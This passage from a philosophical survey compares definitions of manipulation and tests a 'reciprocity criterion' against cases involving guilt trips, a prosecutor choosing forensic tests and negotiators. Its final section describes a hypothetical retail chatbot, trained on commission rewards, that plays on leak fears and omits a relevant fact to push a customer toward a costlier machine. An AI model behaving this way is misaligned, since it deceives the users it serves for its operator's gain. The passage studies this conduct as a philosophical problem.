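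Klenk doubts that this is enough to make the disclosure manipulative. An unfair scoring system would hardly be better if the lenders kept it secret, and people who learn that late payments count against them have learned something true and useful. He agrees with Wang that disclosure can be manipulative, but thinks this depends on why the influencer chose that way of disclosing. A lender might explain its scoring in a video because borrowers will understand a video better than a document, or because a friendly presenter will make them like the lender. In the second case Klenk would call the video manipulative even if every word is true, since he defines manipulation as influence by someone who doesn't choose his methods in order to show people their reasons.

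Suppose, similarly, that Dennis has found that customers trust him more when he mentions his commission early on. He mentions it to Ruth, and she relaxes and stops asking about fees. He used to hide this fact, and now he reveals it because doing so makes her less careful. Anyone who equates manipulation with hidden influence would have to say that he is now hiding his reason for being frank. That is true, but a person can always have a further reason that he hasn't mentioned, so if an unmentioned reason is enough to make influence hidden, nearly all influence is hidden.

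Klenk goes too far when he suggests that a company may also manipulate people if it publishes information about an algorithm merely to satisfy a regulator. Such a company may be lazy or cynical, but it need not be trying to influence its customers.

### What would be left if the target knew everything

Rinofner-Kreidl (2015), in *Epistemic Authority and Manipulation*, describes the relation between manipulator and target as "epistemically asymmetrical". The manipulator knows his aim and his method, and conceals both from the target. She adds that the target may be partly responsible for not realising what is going on. That seems fair to a customer who fails to recognise an obvious sales pitch, but much less fair to Othello, who had good reason to trust Iago.

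We can find out how much of the imbalance comes from this difference in knowledge by imagining that the manipulator explains everything. If the mayor admitted that he had left the tram out of the leaflet because he wanted a road, the voter would look up the tram and decide for herself. If Iago explained himself to Othello, his plot would fail. In cases of trickery like these, nearly all of the manipulator's advantage comes from the difference in knowledge.

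If Mike explained himself to Janice, very little would change. She already knows what he wants, how he is trying to get it and why. He has the upper hand because he can make the trip miserable for her, and will probably go on doing so however many crime statistics she shows him.

Manipulation can occur even with no difference in knowledge. Cohen describes a wife who seduces her husband to keep him at home. He realises this and starts pretending that he needs to go out, so that she will do it again. She sees through the pretence and is happy to carry on. Cohen says that they manipulate each other, though each has worked out what the other is hiding.

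## Definitions by the manipulator's attitude to reasons (1995–2026)

Cohen's husband and wife each know that the other is manipulating them, and both carry on, so a difference in knowledge can't be what makes them manipulators. Many philosophers instead define manipulation by the influencer's attitude to reasons. A friend might tell you that a restaurant is dirty because he thinks you would want to know, or because he would rather eat somewhere else and expects it to put you off. You hear the same words either way, and may have the same good reason to stay away, but people would call him manipulative only in the second case.

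Most of the accounts that follow don't imply that someone who uses reasons like that must ignore any he gets in return.

### Reasons as levers

In 1995 the philosopher Claudia Mills wrote that a manipulator sees reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The manipulator judges an argument by whether it works. Mills defined manipulation as knowingly offering people bad reasons or faulty arguments disguised as good ones.

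Suppose an estate agent tells a couple that house prices in the street always jump in spring, which she knows is untrue. If they show her ten years of figures that disprove this, her opinion of the house won't change, because it never depended on spring prices. She will just start talking about the local school. This connects with the reciprocity criterion, since nobody can change your mind by refuting an argument you never believed. But the agent is closed only to replies to that argument. She might well drop the sale if the couple mentioned that they couldn't afford the mortgage, but giving them a false reason to argue about has made them less likely to mention it.

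Noggle's 1996 definition also uses the image of levers, but the levers are the target's own beliefs, desires and emotions. Each has an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true and relevant, desires should fit what a person thinks she has reason to do, and emotions should draw her attention to what matters most. A manipulator tries to move them away from these settings. This definition covers more than Mills's because it includes making a person feel needlessly guilty without offering her any argument.

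Noggle judges influence by the influencer's own ideals, partly because reasonable people disagree about when an emotion is appropriate, and partly because influencers often don't know the target's ideals. This also makes manipulating similar to lying, since a liar says what he himself believes to be false. On this view, a racist who stirs up fears he thinks are justified is not manipulating anyone. Noggle accepts this, and says that influence is not manipulative "so long as it is sincere", so even a fanatic who would never listen to anyone can pass his test.

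Werner thinks Noggle's definition misses some cases of manipulation and wrongly includes others. He imagines a racist school principal who talks down to a student to make her afraid, because he believes that fear will remind her of her proper place. On Noggle's definition he isn't manipulating her, since he is moving her towards what he considers her ideal state. One day, out of professional habit, he is helpful and encouraging to her. He still thinks it would be better for her to stay uneducated, so he is leading her astray by his own standards, and the definition wrongly classes his help as manipulation.

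### Manipulating people with good reasons

Mills observed that a bad reason can work as well as a good one, or better. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, points out that someone who cares only about what works will also use good reasons whenever they are more effective, so manipulation can't consist in passing off bad reasons as good ones.

In one of his examples, a presidential candidate called Jones quotes Scripture to win over religious conservatives, although he doubts that God exists. Jones relies on the voters' reasoning rather than bypassing it, because he expects them to notice that he seems to share their beliefs and to conclude that they should vote for him.

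Jones misleads his voters, but in another of Gorin's cases the influencer tells no lies. A man plans to tell you an outrageous lie in two months. Until then, he gives you sensible advice and sound arguments to earn your trust. He has to leave the country before the two months are up, so he never tells the lie. Gorin thinks he was manipulating you all along, although you were right to take his advice. The man could also have been open to correction, gladly admitting any mistake you found in his advice because admitting mistakes earns trust. That openness would have been part of his method and would not have changed his plan to lie.

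Something similar is true of Green, another of Gorin's candidates, who cares only about cutting greenhouse gases. She knows she can't win on that issue, so she asks polling experts what voters want and adopts the popular position on everything else. She argues well for these policies, wins, and then pushes through environmental policies that most of her voters oppose. Gorin adds that the popular policies might even be the right ones. Green changes her platform to suit the voters more than most politicians would, but they have no influence on the aim it serves. It is debatable whether she manipulates them by adopting popular policies, since elections are partly meant to make politicians do that. She seems to mistreat the voters more by telling them so little about her climate plans.

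A third case fits the reciprocity criterion much better. Ms Jackson is ninety and very ill, and she insists on an expensive treatment for one of her less serious illnesses. Her doctor thinks it would be wasted on her and has already decided not to provide it. To avoid upsetting her, he tells her that 10% of patients don't survive the treatment, when he could have said that 90% do. She decides that it is too risky. Gorin notes that she didn't refuse the treatment, because the doctor was never offering it. Nothing she said could have changed his decision, and he arranged the conversation so that she wouldn't find that out.

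### Offering only what one accepts

The political theorist Keith Dowding approached the subject indirectly, by describing honest persuasion in a democracy. Under his conditions, a persuader may not appeal to reasons she does not accept or to emotions she does not share. Jones breaks these conditions, and so does a politician who whips up anger about immigration without being angry himself.

Dowding originally also required the persuader to seek the truth together with her listeners and to be willing to change her views. He therefore came closer to the reciprocity criterion than anyone else who has defined the subject by attitudes to reasons. But he offered his conditions as sufficient for persuasion, and didn't say that anyone who fails them is a manipulator.

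In *Manipulation in politics and public policy* (2024), Dowding and Alexandra Oprea turned these ideas into a definition of manipulation and left out the willingness to change. They thought that a joint search for truth was too much to expect of someone addressing a crowd or of a government trying to influence its citizens. Two conditions remain, and anyone who breaks either is manipulating to some degree:

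1. Suitable reasons. The influencer must think that the reasons she gives really support her conclusion, though they need not settle the matter for her. A teetotaller can honestly tell a friend that it is better to buy beer from a local brewery than from a large company.
2. Testimonial honesty. She must mean to give true and relevant information, and must not hide anything that bears on her intentions.

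Dowding and Oprea discuss a letter that the British tax authorities sent to late payers. The authorities added the true statement that nine out of ten taxpayers pay on time, and the payment rate rose by 4.5%. Dowding and Oprea think the letter was probably not manipulative, provided that the officials believed the figure and considered it a suitable reason to pay. No reply from a taxpayer would persuade the officials to stop collecting tax, but it would be absurd to call the letter manipulative on those grounds. This suggests that Dowding and Oprea were right to drop the requirement for cases like this.

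### Excess and carelessness

Marcia Baron treats manipulativeness as a vice. Following Aristotle, who placed each virtue between two vices, she describes it as trying to influence others too much, or in the wrong way, at the wrong time or for the wrong ends. The opposite vice is not trying to influence people when one should, for example by letting a drunk guest drive home.

Baron later wrote that a manipulator needs only to want someone to do something and to be reckless about how she gets them to do it. She need not realise she is doing this. Kate Manne gives the example of Joan, who sends extravagant presents to relatives who don't pay her enough attention. Joan may be trying to make them feel guilty without knowing it. If one of them gently explained how the presents made him feel, she might be horrified and stop. Someone with the vice Baron describes can therefore still be open to influence,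 although the arrogance that Baron finds in manipulative people would make them worse listeners.

Noggle's case of someone who keeps offering unwelcome arguments is an objection to Baron, since it seems to be excess without manipulation.

Klenk defines manipulation entirely by carelessness. For him, a manipulator tries to get someone to do, think or feel something by some method, without caring whether the method shows that person any reasons there may be for doing so. The manipulator may care a great deal whether such reasons exist. A cafeteria manager who believes fruit is good for her customers still manipulates them if she puts it at eye level because people take what they see, and would do so even if the placement showed them nothing about their health. Klenk also counts parents as manipulators when they get small children to do things without explaining why. He thinks this is often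 permissible, since he doesn't regard manipulation as wrong by definition.

Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, argues that Iago is "careless", even though he plots every detail, because he entirely neglects Othello's reasons, which interest him only as a way to make Othello behave as he wants. Klenk compares this to bullshit, which Harry Frankfurt defines as talk by someone who doesn't care whether what he says is true.

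In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk tests for manipulation by asking whether the influencer would have chosen another method if this one had not revealed any reasons. He imagines a politician who gives excellent arguments for protecting the environment only because voters like them. She would have used anything else that won votes, so she manipulates the voters even though her arguments are sound. But Klenk also considers someone, perhaps Mr Spock from *Star Trek*, who can be influenced only by written proofs. Proofs always reveal reasons, so it makes no sense to ask what the sender would do if they didn't. Klenk adds the condition that the chosen method would in fact reveal reasons, but this doesn't seem to help, because proofs meet that condition too. His simpler definition works better here, since the sender may not care whether the proofs reveal reasons.

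Klenk doesn't require the influencer to be open to a reply. He says a marketer who puts up a poster about the real benefits of a new medicine need not care about the aims of the people who pass it, and those people can't reply to a poster. His definition also covers only reasons in favour of what the influencer wants. Breakey's Anna presumably wanted Bob to see the force of the facts she gave him, so she may not count as manipulating him under Klenk's definition, even though she withheld other facts. She probably would under Dowding and Oprea's honesty condition.

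### Mistakes and misused agency

By 2020 Noggle had extended his 1996 definition into what he calls the mistake account, which he also defends in a 2025 book. On this account, manipulation is influence that works by getting someone to make a mistake. A person who falls for a trick ends up with a false belief, an unsuitable emotion or some other faulty state of mind. A person who gives in to pressure does one thing while believing that another would be better, a mistake philosophers call *akrasia*. For example, if Irving nags Tonya into turning down a job she still thinks she should take, he has manipulated her.

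Cohen doubts that pressure works through weakness of will, although this is an attractive way of explaining what nagging has in common with trickery. Tonya might sensibly decide that the job is not worth a month of Irving's sulking. She would then have made no mistake, but it would still seem odd to say that he hadn't manipulated her. People who discover that they have been manipulated also tend to feel violated, and making a mistake doesn't seem bad in quite that way.

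The mistake account does not cover whether the influencer would listen. The two are indirectly connected, though, because a person who has false beliefs or is too worn down to act on her own judgment will struggle to give a good reply. Irving could be willing to yield to a strong objection while making sure Tonya is too tired to think of one.

Massimo Renzo, also writing in 2025, puts more emphasis on how the manipulator uses the target. On his account, to manipulate people is to interfere intentionally with their efforts to respond to their reasons, so that they do the wrong thing or do the right thing for the wrong reason. Renzo agrees with Gorin that the manipulator leaves the target's reasoning working. The manipulator needs that reasoning, which in Renzo's phrase is "turned against itself". Iago's use of Othello, for example, depends on Othello's ability to draw conclusions from a handkerchief.

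Renzo thinks this explains why manipulation is wrong even when it helps the target. Suppose Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner and is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into sticking to her decision. Although he is helping her get what she wanted, Renzo thinks he is still imposing an end of his own, which is that she achieve hers, instead of leaving her free to choose whether to pursue it.

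Irving need not have a fixed aim, though the word "imposing" suggests that he does. He might have dropped his plan if Tonya had calmly told him that her partner had changed. Renzo's complaint is about what Irving did to Tonya's reasoning, and it would stand even if Irving had been ready to hear her out. Noggle raises a difficulty for accounts of this kind, which is that there are many sorts of reasons, including moral ones, selfish ones and ones the person has never thought of. Until someone specifies which of them a manipulator interferes with, it is hard to tell whether the definition is right.

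### Operating people like machines

Cohen gave up the search for a strict definition in his 2025 book, *The Concept and Ethics of Manipulation*. He thinks "manipulation" is a cluster concept, meaning that cases resemble clear examples to varying degrees and no feature is both necessary and sufficient. A metaphor holds the cluster together. In *Manipulation and Respect for Persons*, Cohen (2025) writes that the essence of manipulation is treating others as if they were machines, which he calls "mechanification".

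How well the metaphor fits depends partly on whether the influencer intends to work on the person in that way, acts on her mind, exploits her psychological weaknesses or hides what he is doing. It also depends on whether the effects are unwelcome to her and how far the influence departs from what people would expect in the situation.

The list doesn't include being closed to a reply, although that fits the metaphor, since people don't reason with machines. But people who operate machines pay close attention to them. A pilot constantly watches the instruments and adjusts the controls. A skilled manipulator likewise watches the other person's face and keeps responding to her reactions, but he treats them as instrument readings rather than as reasons.

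Cohen also disagrees with most of the others about whether manipulation is bad. He denies that it always shows disrespect, and *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation* argues that no feature that could make it wrong, such as deception or exploitation, is present in every case. He even thinks it has a central role as a "lubricant" of social frictions. For example, a host might quietly play on a shy guest's vanity to help him relax. This is harmless, but many people would say it isn't manipulation.

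### Two versions of Mike

The accounts disagree about Mike, who made Janice feel guilty about her trip to New York by telling her how frightened her parents would be. Suppose instead that he only shows her crime figures he believes, including those that weaken his case, answers her questions and leaves the decision to her. He is completely honest, but nothing she could say would change his mind about the trip.

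| Account | Is Mike's guilt trip manipulation? | Is his honest but immovable argument manipulation? |
|---|---|---|
| Mills | No, because he thinks her parents' fear is a good reason | No |
| Noggle (1996) | No, because he thinks she ought to feel guilty | No |
| Gorin | Yes, if he would have pressed her just as hard about a safe city | No, unless he knows that he is ignoring reasons |
| Dowding and Oprea | No, if her parents are as frightened as he says | No |
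| Baron | Yes, because he pushes too hard on a decision that is hers | No, if he stops when she asks him to |
| Klenk | Yes, because he uses guilt without caring whether it shows her any reasons | No |
| Noggle (mistake account) | Yes, if her guilt is excessive or she cancels against her own judgment | No |
| Renzo | Only if he means to distort her response to her reasons | No |
| Cohen | To some degree, because he works on a weak spot, though openly | Hardly at all |
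| Reciprocity criterion, strong version | Yes, if nothing she says would change his aim | Yes |

Mike's guilt trip does not count as manipulation for Mills, Noggle in 1996, or Dowding and Oprea, because their tests depend on whether the influencer believes in what he is offering, and Mike does. That seems a weakness in their accounts, since knowing he was sincere would not make his behaviour easier for Janice to bear. Anne Barnhill, who invented the case, amended Noggle's definition so that it also depends on whether the influence is likely to harm the target's interests.

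The honest version of Mike passes every test except the strong reciprocity criterion. These nine results aren't independent evidence against the criterion, because most of these philosophers assumed that honest argument is the opposite of manipulation and built their definitions to match. Still, a defender of the strong version has to explain how Mike has manipulated Janice, when she has all the facts he has and can book the flight whether or not he agrees.

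Gorin's account could be closer to the reciprocity criterion than the table suggests. In a 2018 essay that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he describes manipulation as influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons". If Mike would keep arguing against the trip even if New York became the safest city in the world, his influence doesn't track reasons, however honest he is. But he believes he is following the evidence, so the failure isn't deliberate and he doesn't meet Gorin's definition. Without the word "deliberately", the definition would count Mike and many stubborn parents as manipulators.

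Mike's closed mind would matter much more if Janice needed his permission or his money. Ms Jackson did need her doctor's agreement, and he had made up his mind before she spoke. But if he had told her that he wouldn't provide the treatment, she would have known his decision and could have complained or asked for another doctor, even though his mind would have been just as closed.

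## Cases that test the reciprocity criterion

When Mike argued honestly with Janice about New York, nothing she said could have changed his mind. The strong version of the reciprocity criterion therefore counts his arguing as manipulation. Some people might accept that Mike manipulated Janice, because a father who never gives way can wear his daughter down without meaning to. It is harder to accept that people are manipulative when they have good reason never to change their minds.

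### A teacher, a lawyer and a campaigner

A mathematics teacher wants her class to believe that no fraction is equal to the square root of 2. She asks them to suppose that some fraction a/b is, and that it is in lowest terms. Then a² = 2b², so a² is even, and a must be even too. If a = 2c, then 4c² = 2b², so b² = 2c² and b is also even. But then 2 divides both a and b, so the fraction was not in lowest terms.

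A teacher proves to her class that √2 is irrational, starting from the assumption that it equals a fraction a/b. No pupil will make her doubt the theorem, yet it would be strange to call her a manipulator. The pupils can check each step and don't have to trust her. They can also influence her proof, though not her conclusion. If one of them asks why a has to be even just because a² is, she will realise that she skipped a step and fill it in.

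A defender of the strong version can answer that being open only means being ready to yield to a good objection. There is no good objection to a correct proof, so the teacher hasn't ignored one. But this makes the criterion hard to use in a real dispute. A man who believes the earth is flat will also say that he would yield to a good objection and has never heard one. To tell whether he is open, we would have to judge whether the objections he dismissed were good, and he would disagree with us about that.

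A defence lawyer has a fixed aim even if she privately thinks her client is guilty. She tells the jurors that the only witness was sixty metres away at dusk, and they have to listen in silence. But they know whose side she is on, and the prosecutor will answer her, so they will hear the case against her client even though she would never make it herself.

Lawyers can manipulate juries. The philosopher Sophie Gibert describes a lawyer who picks an expert witness because he is charismatic and a family man. Gibert thinks this isn't wrong, but Parmer (2024), in *Manipulation in Work and Play*, replies that people have long disagreed about how far lawyers may go to win. American judges can exclude even relevant evidence if it is likely to mislead the jury. But some defenders of hard-fought trials argue that if lawyers had to disclose whatever hurt their case, they would investigate less and courts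 would have less evidence. This disagreement is about the lawyer's methods, so it would be irrelevant to object that the jurors couldn't talk her out of defending her client.

Suppose a campaigner against slavery in 1850s Boston describes a man whose owner sold his children. She may be willing to change her mind about tactics, such as whether to boycott sugar grown by enslaved people, but she will never come to think that slavery is acceptable. Most people today would think less of her if she were open to that view. A defender of the criterion could exempt her by limiting it to questions on which reasonable people disagree. But many of her contemporaries thought slavery was such a question, and they would have called her closed-minded.

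Any of these people could become a manipulator. The teacher could mock pupils for asking questions until they stop, and the campaigner could invent an atrocity. The mockery and the fabrication would then be grounds for objection besides their certainty.

### A prosecutor who hides nothing

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who is completely transparent and has a fixed aim. He wants the judge to convict the defendant, guilty or not. The judge wants to reach the correct verdict and considers convicting an innocent person as bad as acquitting a guilty one, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. Before the investigation, both put that probability at 0.3.

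The prosecutor decides how to investigate, for example which forensic tests to order. The judge knows what the prosecutor has chosen and why, and the law requires the prosecutor to report the full result honestly.

If he finds out nothing, she acquits everyone. If he orders a test that always reveals the truth, she convicts 30% of defendants. But he can do better with a less accurate test. Suppose the culprit left blood at the scene, and three in seven people share the culprit's blood group. A blood-group test will match every guilty defendant and 3/7 of the innocent ones. The prosecutor could have ordered a DNA test, but he orders this one. Out of 100 defendants, the results are:

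| | Guilty | Innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match (reported as "guilty") | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| No match (reported as "innocent") | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| All defendants | 30 | 70 | 100 |

By Bayes's rule, the probability that a defendant who matches is guilty is

(0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5.

That is just enough for a conviction, so the judge convicts 60% of defendants while knowing that only 30% are guilty. The prosecutor can't raise the conviction rate any further. If the test matched a share q of innocent people, the probability of guilt after a match would be 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7q). This falls below 0.5 when q is more than 3/7, and the judge then acquits everyone again.

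The judge reasons perfectly and believes nothing false, but the test doesn't make her right more often. If she relies on it, she is right about 70 of the 100 defendants (30 guilty and 40 innocent), the same number as if she ignored it and acquitted everyone. A DNA test would have made her right about all 100. She would be harder to exploit if she cared more about not convicting innocent people. If she required a 0.9 probability of guilt to convict, the prosecutor could get convictions in at most 0.3/0.9 of cases, or about 33%.

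None of this is obviously manipulation. Kamenica and Gentzkow write that such a person acts "with the intent of manipulating her action for his own benefit", but they may only mean that he steers it. Klenk might call it manipulation, since the prosecutor picked the test for the convictions it would bring and not for what it would show the judge. But on most other accounts the prosecutor isn't a manipulator, because he hides nothing and causes no mistake in the judge's reasoning.

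The judge's best complaint is that the prosecutor alone decides which tests to run. If she could order a DNA test herself, he would lose his advantage, however determined he was to convict. His control over her evidence is unfair, but that seems different from manipulating her. A real jury might be different, because many jurors would hear that the test never misses a guilty person and forget how many innocent people it matches. If the prosecutor were counting on that mistake, he would be manipulating them.

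### Leaving out a true fact

The prosecutor has to report what he finds, but the campaigner doesn't. Suppose she knows that Jamaica exported much less sugar after Britain freed the people enslaved there in the 1830s. She rightly thinks this is no reason to keep anyone in slavery. But she expects some listeners to take it as one, so she never mentions it.

This is what Anna did when she kept facts about fetal development from Bob. Breakey would call it rational manipulation too, unless the campaigner's listeners have a compelling reason to expect a one-sided case. People at a rally against slavery expect one, but a stranger who asks her over dinner how things have gone in Jamaica since emancipation probably expects a full answer. A speaker who has only ten minutes and uses them for her strongest arguments isn't manipulating anyone either, though Breakey thinks lack of time is no longer an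 excuse in a long conversation.

She might argue that slavery is so terrible that she may leave out facts that would help to preserve it. Breakey allows that the consequences could justify this in rare and urgent cases, but not in ordinary life. Leaving them out is also risky, because if the stranger later hears about the sugar from a slaveholder, he may feel tricked and stop believing her about anything. She could have told him about it herself and explained that many freed people had left the plantations to grow their own food.

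Breakey is more lenient about teaching children. He allows a primary school teacher to leave out true facts that would confuse her pupils, partly because the duty to respect autonomy is weaker with children and partly because she is helping them become able to judge her choices later. He adds that some pupils may still resent the omissions as adults.

Withheld evidence also raises doubts about whether manipulators have to be closed to influence. A more open-minded Anna might read her opponents' books and be willing to give up her view of abortion if Bob made a good case against it. She would still keep the facts from him, because she trusts herself, but not him, to interpret them. She seems to manipulate him while being open to his influence. A defender can say, as with the surgeon who chose reassuring words, that she isn't really open if she has made a good reply less likely, but that is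 again a complaint about what she hid.

### Manipulators who change each other

The defender has no such reply if both people get to use their openness. Suppose Rosa is selling her bakery to Paul. He keeps telling her she is the best baker in the county, because he has noticed that praise makes her generous. She brings pastries to every meeting, hoping he will feel he owes her something. The legal scholar Jonathan Cohen, whom Parmer cites, discusses small favours of this kind in his work on respectful negotiation.

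Rosa and Paul also listen to each other. Paul plans to stop making rye bread until Rosa convinces him that he would lose the regular customers. He convinces her that she would be bored if she retired completely, so she agrees to work two days a week. Although each has changed what the other wants by giving good reasons, they have still manipulated each other over the price.

A defender of the criterion could look at each tactic separately and say that the pastries work on Paul whatever he says to Rosa. That is true, but it doesn't show that Rosa is closed to influence, and other accounts can already explain what is manipulative about the pastries.

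Lovers who manipulate each other are often a weaker counterexample. Suppose each flirts with other people to make the other jealous. He cancels a trip to keep an eye on her, and she drops a friend to keep him happy. They have changed each other, but neither has given the other a reason or listened to one, and both could be as closed as Mr Collins.

Sarah Buss argued in 2005 that the duty not to manipulate people has little to do with autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides her argument into two parts. First, manipulators usually leave people to make their own choices, and depend on their doing so. Second, an autonomous person wouldn't necessarily refuse to be manipulated, because manipulation is "often quite benign and even valuable". Her main example is the cultivation of romantic love. A woman might read a man's message in the morning, wait until evening to answer it,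 and wear a perfume he once said he liked. He would probably enjoy this more than a frank report on her feelings, and he may be doing much the same to her.

One possible reply is that false beliefs and pressure do reduce a person's autonomy, even if she still makes the final choice. Another is that manipulation isn't wrongful if it is of a kind people would accept. The second reply is attractive, but someone who agrees to courtship doesn't agree to every trick people use in it. For example, a man would forgive a woman for answering him late, but not for hiding that she was married.

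Courtship also suggests that whether influence is acceptable doesn't depend on whether it is mutual. It is acceptable for a man to try to charm a woman who has no interest in charming him, as long as he stops if she says no. The jealous couple treat each other badly even if they do so equally.

### Four ways to repair the criterion

The reciprocity criterion might do better if it asked for less than a willingness to give up one's aim.

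The criterion could require openness about reasons but not about goals. The teacher would correct her proof, and the campaigner would stop telling a story that turned out to be false. This version would also count the estate agent as manipulative, because she just moved on to the local school when the couple refuted her claim about spring prices. But it doesn't apply when someone influences others without giving reasons, as Rosa does with her pastries.

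The criterion could also require people to stop trying to influence someone who gives them a good reason to stop. This works well for pressure, including nagging, but badly for trickery, because people who don't know they are being tricked won't ask the trickster to stop. It also classifies someone who keeps offering unwanted arguments as manipulative, though Noggle considered such a person merely annoying.

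A third repair, close to Johnstone's rule about devices, requires that the roles be reversible. It explains what is unfair about the prosecutor. If the defence could order tests too, every defendant whose blood group matched would ask for a DNA test, since he would go to prison without one. The judge would then convict only the 30 guilty ones. But this requirement has the same weakness as Johnstone's rule, since Rosa and Paul pass it easily.

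The philosopher Patricia Greenspan suggested a different approach in a 2003 paper. She thinks that when manipulation is objectionable, it is because the manipulator sets unfair terms for dealing with the other person, taking more than a fair share of power over her choices. What is fair depends on the relationship. We let friends cheer us up by distracting us from our troubles, and we let teachers pretend to be more enthusiastic than they are. A subordinate who can't speak openly may be justified in letting her boss think her idea was his.

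| Case | Open about reasons | Stops when given good reason | Reversible roles | Fair terms (Greenspan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher's proof | Passes | Passes | Passes, since a pupil could correct her in the same way | Passes |
| The defence lawyer | Fails, if she keeps using an argument that she knows is bad | Passes, since the judge can stop her | Passes, since the prosecutor may do the same | Passes, if she keeps to the rules of the court |
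| Mike's guilt trip | Passes, since Janice's parents really are frightened | Fails | Passes, if he would accept the same from her | Probably fails, since the trip is her decision |
| Rosa and Paul | Passes | Passes, if they would stop when asked | Passes | Depends on what people expect in such a sale |
| Anna's silence | Passes, if she would listen to Bob's objections | Passes, since he doesn't know what to object to | Fails, if she would mind his choosing her evidence | Fails, since he expected a frank discussion |

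Greenspan's approach gives the most believable answers, but mainly because it leaves so much to judgment. To apply it, we have to know which terms are fair, and we can't rely on custom for that, since many customs are unfair. She recognises that someone other than the target may have given the manipulator his role, perhaps within an unjust system, but she doesn't say when that is legitimate.

One of Greenspan's examples does preserve something of the original idea of reciprocity. A boss describes each unpleasant task as an alternative to an even worse one he could have assigned. In a version that a student reported to her, the employees also had to talk as if they had volunteered. They may know exactly what he is doing, but they can't say so. Greenspan thinks the main trouble is that he keeps the terms "off the bargaining table". A boss who refused to reconsider the tasks but let people complain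 about them would be much less manipulative.

### Does one-sidedness explain the wrong?

Gibert's work suggests that non-reciprocity alone can't be what makes manipulation wrong, which is a separate question from whether it defines manipulation. In the opening of *The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation*, reproduced in Soziopolis' *Philosophy & Public Affairs 51 (2023), 4* (2023), she rejects the common view that manipulation is wrong because it impairs or bypasses the target's reasoning. On her "Reductive View", manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right, specifically a right against interference.

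Parmer describes several of Gibert's examples. A saleswoman shows a customer the suits first, so that the ties will seem cheap. A basketball player taunts an opponent for playing it safe, so that he will take risks and play badly. Gibert thinks neither does anything wrong. She also thinks a negotiator may play on a man's ego, but may not bring up sensitive information to make him too ashamed to negotiate well.

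Parmer answers that people can accept being manipulated in some settings even though manipulation is normally wrong. Boxers are allowed to knock each other out, for example, though knocking people out is usually wrong. Accepting one kind of treatment also doesn't mean accepting every kind. Letting someone into your house doesn't give them permission to break the furniture. Similarly, the man in the negotiation may have accepted some manipulation without giving up his privacy.

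Gibert's view also has trouble with a case she discusses herself. Molly and Sue both like Tom, who is not tall. Molly tells him, truthfully, that Sue has only ever dated tall men, hoping he will wrongly conclude that Sue isn't interested. Gibert says Molly violates Tom's right not to be misled. Parmer objects that Gibert has no general theory of such rights, so she can produce one whenever she needs it. Gibert also has to explain why so many people complain about being manipulated if manipulation is never really the problem. These are fair objections, though Parmer doesn't say what makes manipulation wrong either.

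One can accept part of Gibert's view and still find a place for reciprocity, because people sometimes have a right to a hearing. Suppose a company has already decided to fire Sam, but it holds a disciplinary hearing so that he will leave quietly. He spends a week preparing his defence. The panel's closed minds are a large part of the wrong, because Sam was entitled to a decision that his answers could affect. The panel also manipulates him by pretending that his answers could affect it. Ms Jackson's doctor did something similar by discussing a treatment with her after deciding not to provide it.

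Pupils have no comparable right to make their teacher reconsider a theorem, and jurors have no right to an open-minded defence lawyer. Breakey treats Anna's failure to learn from Bob as emblematic of her disrespect, but it isn't his main objection to what she did. Janice needs Mike to stop his guilt trip once she has understood how he feels, and he could do that without agreeing with her about New York.

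## Defining manipulation by AI systems (2021–2026)

Most accounts of manipulation start from a manipulator who wants something, as Mike and Janice both do. Software is harder to judge. Suppose Maya asks a shopping chatbot on a retailer's website to help her choose a washing machine. Two machines would suit her equally well. One costs €500 and earns the company that runs the chatbot a €10 commission, while the other costs €900 and earns it €90. The company trained the chatbot by rewarding it for the commission it brought in. Nobody told it to mislead anyone, but in training it learned that customers spend more when they worry about leaks.

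The chatbot tells Maya, truthfully, that washing machines sometimes leak and ruin the ceiling of the flat below, and that the €900 model has a valve to prevent this. It doesn't mention that the €500 model has the same valve. When she objects to the price, it offers her monthly instalments, and she buys the €900 model. She knows that she is talking to a chatbot, but not that anyone earns a commission.

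If a human sales assistant did this on purpose, most people would say he manipulated her. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether the chatbot manipulated her, because it may not have purposes.

### Can something without intentions manipulate?

In a 2022 chapter on gamification, Gorin holds that only people can be manipulators in the full sense. A manipulator has to act deliberately, which for him means giving some thought to the means as well as intending the result. He calls algorithms and platforms only "derivatively manipulative" and compares them to a chef's gloves. The gloves may give the chef a better grip on a knife, but it would be odd to say that they manipulate it. On this view, if anyone manipulated Maya, it was the company, and the chatbot was its tool.

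This works well if someone at the company knew how the chatbot was making its sales, but badly if nobody did. The philosopher Jessica Pepp and her co-authors describe such a case in Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), a short version of their paper "Manipulative Machines". An engineer at Instagram builds an algorithm to show people videos and adverts that interest them, and measures their interest by viewing time and clicks. The algorithm ends up showing Americans of all political views gun adverts and far-right videos that call for insurrection. Some viewers like the videos, but others find them repulsive and can't look away. The engineer didn't expect this and so hasn't tried to manipulate anyone. Yet something seems to have manipulated the viewers who hate what they are watching.

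Simply dropping intention from the definition would make it too broad. Daniel, who has been sober for three months, sees a stranger who looks like the former partner he used to drink with, and suddenly wants to get drunk. The stranger has affected him without engaging his reason, but hasn't manipulated him. Pepp and her co-authors therefore add a condition. A feature or behaviour is manipulative if it tends to influence people in ways that bypass their rational decision-making, and if this tendency partly explains why it is there. The effect on Daniel doesn't explain why the stranger looks that way, but the algorithm shows the videos partly because they keep people watching longer than they would rationally choose to.

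The chatbot talks about leaks because doing so raised its sales in training, so it meets the added condition. It is less clear that the chatbot bypasses Maya's reasoning, since she does reason, though from incomplete information. The definition may still be too broad. A newborn's cry probably evolved because it gets parents out of bed before they have thought about it, and few people would call a newborn a manipulator. One could answer that the parents would have chosen to get up anyway.

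Klenk also thinks that technology can manipulate people whether or not it has intentions. His idea of manipulation as careless influence seems to fit Maya's chatbot, which can't care whether she sees her reasons, but it would also fit a satnav, which doesn't care about drivers' reasons. For machines, it would be better to ask whether the designers cared. The company that trained Maya's chatbot rewarded it only for commission.

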